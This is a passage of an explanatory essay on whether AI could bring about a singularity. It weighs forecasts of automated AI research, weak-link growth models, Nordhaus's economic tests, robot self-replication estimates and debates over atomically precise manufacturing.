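In the debate that Patel hosted in November, Erdil gave a software-only singularity a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years. He meant something like ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold speed-up. METR estimates a twofold speed-up for Anthropic. Erdil argued that the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in a twentyfold speed-up, not that one is impossible.

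His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He then expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly as progress accelerates. His argument therefore depends on AI overcoming its limits before they stall progress, while Erdil doubts that AI could improve itself that far on a fixed stock of chips.

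Patel's own forecast requires less than a twentyfold speed-up. In his reply to his critics, he imagines automated research making as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so this is about six times the past rate. The forecast doesn't strictly require r to be above 1. In the example where r is 0.8, A takes ten years to reach 243. If automation made research ten times as fast from the first day, A would reach 243 in one year, and growth would slow only after that.

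People who disagree about r may therefore expect much the same progress in the first year or two. They disagree more about how long the acceleration would last and whether it could produce abilities far beyond those of the best human experts without a new kind of AI.

### The measurement that would decide

The METR researchers say the most uncertain part of the loop is how much improvements in AI speed up the search for better algorithms. The most useful experiment would measure this with a fixed number of chips. A company could have successive generations of AI do research on those chips, each starting from its predecessor's work, and record how long each doubling of efficiency took.

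Each doubling should take about 13 per cent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 15 per cent more if r is 0.8. The measurements are too rough to show these differences after one or two doublings, but after five the growth rate would have doubled in the first case and halved in the second. Five doublings take about 18 months at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain in efficiency each year.

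The experiment would also need a good measure of efficiency. Patel suggests several, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Ord warns against using METR's task lengths, because they could become infinite if AI did one kind of computer work with perfect reliability, even if it still couldn't learn on the job.

He also warns that no measurement over a limited range can prove that an explosion will continue, because growth depends on what happens at levels of ability nobody has reached. He would therefore track whether the returns to research are rising or falling, and how much companies can shorten each generation. He suggests governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

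If the doublings kept getting faster with a fixed stock of chips, Naam's estimate would be wrong and Erdil would have good reason to raise his. If they slowed from the start, Kokotajlo's forecast would depend on faster growth in computing power or on a new method. If they sped up for a year and then abruptly stalled, even though the AI researchers were still finding and testing plenty of ideas, the company would probably have reached the limit of its design.

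## Whether a singularity also needs new physical technologies

Even if those doublings never stalled and software became far more intelligent than any person, existing machines and workers would at first still produce the world's food, houses, medicines and electricity.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, so by his standard superintelligent software would be enough. Economic definitions also require much faster growth. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* points out that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, and that the Industrial Revolution cut this to about 15 years. Another jump of that size would mean doubling every three months. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus uses a much lower threshold of 20 per cent growth a year, which doubles an economy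 in just under four years. By either economic standard, whether a singularity needs new physical technologies depends on what superintelligent software could do with the machines we already have.

### The half that stays slow

Suppose a workshop spends ten hours designing a cabinet and ten hours building it. If AI does the design instantly, each cabinet takes ten hours instead of twenty, and output doubles. A thousand times more intelligence adds nothing further unless it also speeds up the building. If only a tenth of the work had been building, output could have risen tenfold. AI research faces the same limit when experiments have to wait for chips.

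Charles Jones, whose equation for research appeared in the previous section, has built a model of the whole economy on this idea with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, illustrate it with the formula

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task a "weak link". If people do only a little of one task, output stays finite even with an infinite amount of all the others.

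If σ is ½, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, with one term for each task. Suppose there are 20 tasks, each done at a level of 20, so that Y is 1. Machines then take over the tasks one at a time and do an unlimited amount of each.

| Tasks automated | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 |
| 19 | 20 |
| 20 | Unlimited |

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) notes that Jones concludes this even though he accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

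Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. The historical figures are shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic".

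Both runs base their pace of automation on history. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects to this. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30 per cent. In the model, growth explodes once the last weak links are gone. The two sides differ mainly over when that will happen, which the model can't settle.

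Weak links delay benefits more than harms. Jones points out that breaking one link can damage the whole chain, for example if somebody uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. Software alone could therefore make life very unpredictable.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asks whether information can replace labour, energy and materials. If it can do so easily, growth will rise without limit; otherwise, better computers will eventually stop mattering to growth. In one simulation, he set the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour at 1.25 and let the technology improve by 10 per cent a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart.

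He then looked for six signs of this process in American data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | About 1, with too much uncertainty to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
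| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers themselves had begun to fall | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
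| Uncounted gains from computing appear in other industries | No broad increase | Negative |

The dates come from linear extrapolation. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share was around 40 per cent in 2015, and at 0.47 percentage points a year it would take 85 years to double. Linear extrapolation is a poor way to date a singularity, though, because growth is supposed to accelerate.

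Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021, and later evidence is no more favourable to a singularity. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Young that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5, which would turn the ambiguous result negative. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson found that American growth was still average and unemployment was below 5 per cent.

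These are good reasons to think no economic singularity had begun, but they are weaker evidence about what full automation would do. Nordhaus remarks that a pilot's productivity doubles when an aircraft's crew falls from two to one, and becomes infinite when it falls from one to none. An economy could likewise look ordinary by most of his tests until it was fully automated.

### From ideas to factories

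Thompson's figures fit the argument of two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. They separate inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use the products well. Better AI directly speeds up only the first. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little at first, because they kept the layout they had built around a single steam engine. The big gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

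Kapoor and Narayanan, in a 2026 reply to Thompson, list the remaining speed limits as building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation. They add that someone who wants to misuse AI can skip most of this. Their argument is strongest for AI that people use as a tool, which is what they expect it to remain. It would be weaker for companies run by AI from the start, which would have no old habits to change but would still need permits and buildings.

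The Manhattan Project is a common example of how much it can take to turn an idea into a physical device. The historian Alex Wellerstein breaks down its cost on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, took 4 per cent of the money. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, took 63 per cent, and Hanford, which made plutonium, took 21 per cent. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same dollar amounts as Wellerstein, including about $74 million for Los Alamos and $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge.

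Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, applies these figures to AI in a column in News India Times. He compares Los Alamos to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and quotes Robert Oppenheimer's 1945 testimony to Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". He argues that an advantage in thinking isn't enough to build a power grid or a supply chain overnight.

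That is true, but the share of money spent on something doesn't measure how difficult it was. The government built two enormous plants at Oak Ridge that separated uranium in different ways, for about $500 million each, because nobody knew which would work. Better scientists might have made one of them unnecessary, saving a quarter of the project's budget. The project is good evidence that geniuses need factories, but the plants took about two years to build, so it doesn't suggest that factories must take decades.

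### Robots that build robots

Researchers at Forethought expect the factories to multiply too. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages.

| Stage | Growth they expect | New physical technology? |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Output rises about tenfold within a few years | No |
| Robots build robots and factories | Doubling about once a year at first | Mostly no, if present kinds of robot are good enough |
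| Nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks | Yes |

The first stage needs little more than cameras and earpieces, through which AI could tell an untrained person how to do an expert's job. This stage has no doubling time because human workers can't be manufactured. Output rises only until everyone is working as well as AI can direct them.

Robots remove that limit. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and nobody invented anything after AGI. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and what equipment each one owns, to work out how quickly the whole set of industries could copy itself. If $100 worth of factories, mines and robots can supply its own materials, replace whatever wears out, and still produce new equipment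 at a rate of $60 a year, the total doubles in about 14 months, provided the new equipment goes straight to work.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer account of the calculation, adds one obstacle at a time. These figures are for plants that run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance:

| Obstacle added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months |
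| Cost of robots and AI chips | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots would barely slow growth. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Oil is a bigger problem, since quadrupling the economy would use up most of what is left. Running everything on solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 17 or 18.

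The slowest case in the table still amounts to growth of about 38 per cent a year, nearly twice Nordhaus's threshold. But even with free labour and every machine running 168 hours a week, output would take six months to double, which is too slow for the three-month doubling. On these figures, existing kinds of machines could produce the economic singularity that Nordhaus defines, but another jump as large as the Industrial Revolution would require better ways of making things.

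The growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two.

Binder also answers the weak-links argument. If people still had to do one task in 20, all the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He treats this as room for several years of growth, and thinks somebody would have automated the last task by then. The 20-task example also gives a 20-fold increase with one task left, though Jones calls that task a bottleneck.

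They also measure different things. Binder counts steel, machines and electricity, and doesn't convert them into GDP because their prices would collapse. Ten doublings would increase their quantity about a thousandfold. But if people still wanted human singers and babysitters, those services might take up most of their spending, and measured economic growth could look modest. A forecast of slow GDP growth therefore doesn't rule out a singularity in production.

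### Hands, repairs and gearboxes

Binder assumes robots could do the work once AI is good enough to control them. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra debate how soon AI and its machines could sustain themselves if every person died. Lee thinks robot hands lack the touch and precision of human ones, but he worries at least as much about durability. A robot whose elbow motor failed every week would have to keep going back to the factory. At $30 an hour, a robot earns about $5,000 a week, so one that broke beyond repair after a week would recover only a sixth of its $30,000 price. Lee's favourite example is a company whose delivery robots, simple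 boxes on wheels, already seemed to work well six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

Ajeya Cotra of METR replies that humanoid robots are held back more by their control than by their bodies. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra expects that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because it is valuable, or that AI will work it out by trial and error.

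An industrial explosion doesn't require self-sufficiency, because a machine economy could grow enormously while people still did some of the jobs. Lee guesses that the jobs robots couldn't do might need millions of people, or even hundreds of millions. A hundred million would be about one in 35 of the world's workers, which by Binder's reasoning would leave room for production to grow about 35-fold.

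The number of robots is a more immediate limit. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The world's supply of precision gearboxes, which let small motors move heavy limbs, would cap production at roughly 500,000 a year. If robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even 10 million is few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. But if production were 10 million in 2030 and then doubled every year, the total number built would pass a billion in 2036. Starting from 1 million instead would delay this by a little over three years.

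More gearboxes, tougher motors and better fingers would all be improvements to existing technology. Lee says they may not be enough, because living hands heal themselves and nobody knows how to manufacture anything that does. If robots needed that ability, the second stage would require an invention too.

### Building with molecules

The third stage would certainly need new physical technology. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing, a term from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used that word to mean technology that arranges individual atoms and molecules into complex structures to an exact design, as Barbarous Relic's *Our atomically-precise future* (2014) explains.

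Drexler's case begins with living cells, which already contain molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, makes proteins by following instructions to join small molecules in a set order. He argued that engineers could use crude early machines to build stiffer and faster ones, and eventually factories full of tiny arms that could make almost anything, including more factories. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* calculated that a system of this kind could build a kilogram-sized object within hours. If that object were another such system, the number of systems could double within hours.

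The physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines* (2004), accepts that cells contain molecular machines but thinks they support a different conclusion. At that scale, water acts like a very thick fluid, surfaces stick together, and moving molecules constantly collide with everything. Proteins work in these conditions because they are soft, and the collisions help them change shape and assemble. Drexler's rigid gears and arms would have to work against the same forces. Jones also objects that most of what people now sell or study as nanotechnology, such as fine particles, coatings and smaller electronic components, isn't a step towards Drexler's factories, so progress in those fields could continue for decades without bringing the factories closer.

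If he is right, nobody can forecast the third stage by extending a trend, the way Binder forecasts robots. A superintelligence might find the missing steps, but it would depend on laboratories for a while because it would have to test how real molecules behave.

A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests a route closer to Jones's view of biology. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, so engineers might grow large numbers of small creatures and merge them into bigger biological robots. This would also be a new technology, since no factory makes machines that way. Lee thinks a biological replacement for steel and plastic might take decades to develop. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in the laboratory work, and that such self-replicating machines might arrive before humanoid robots are good enough to run the economy.
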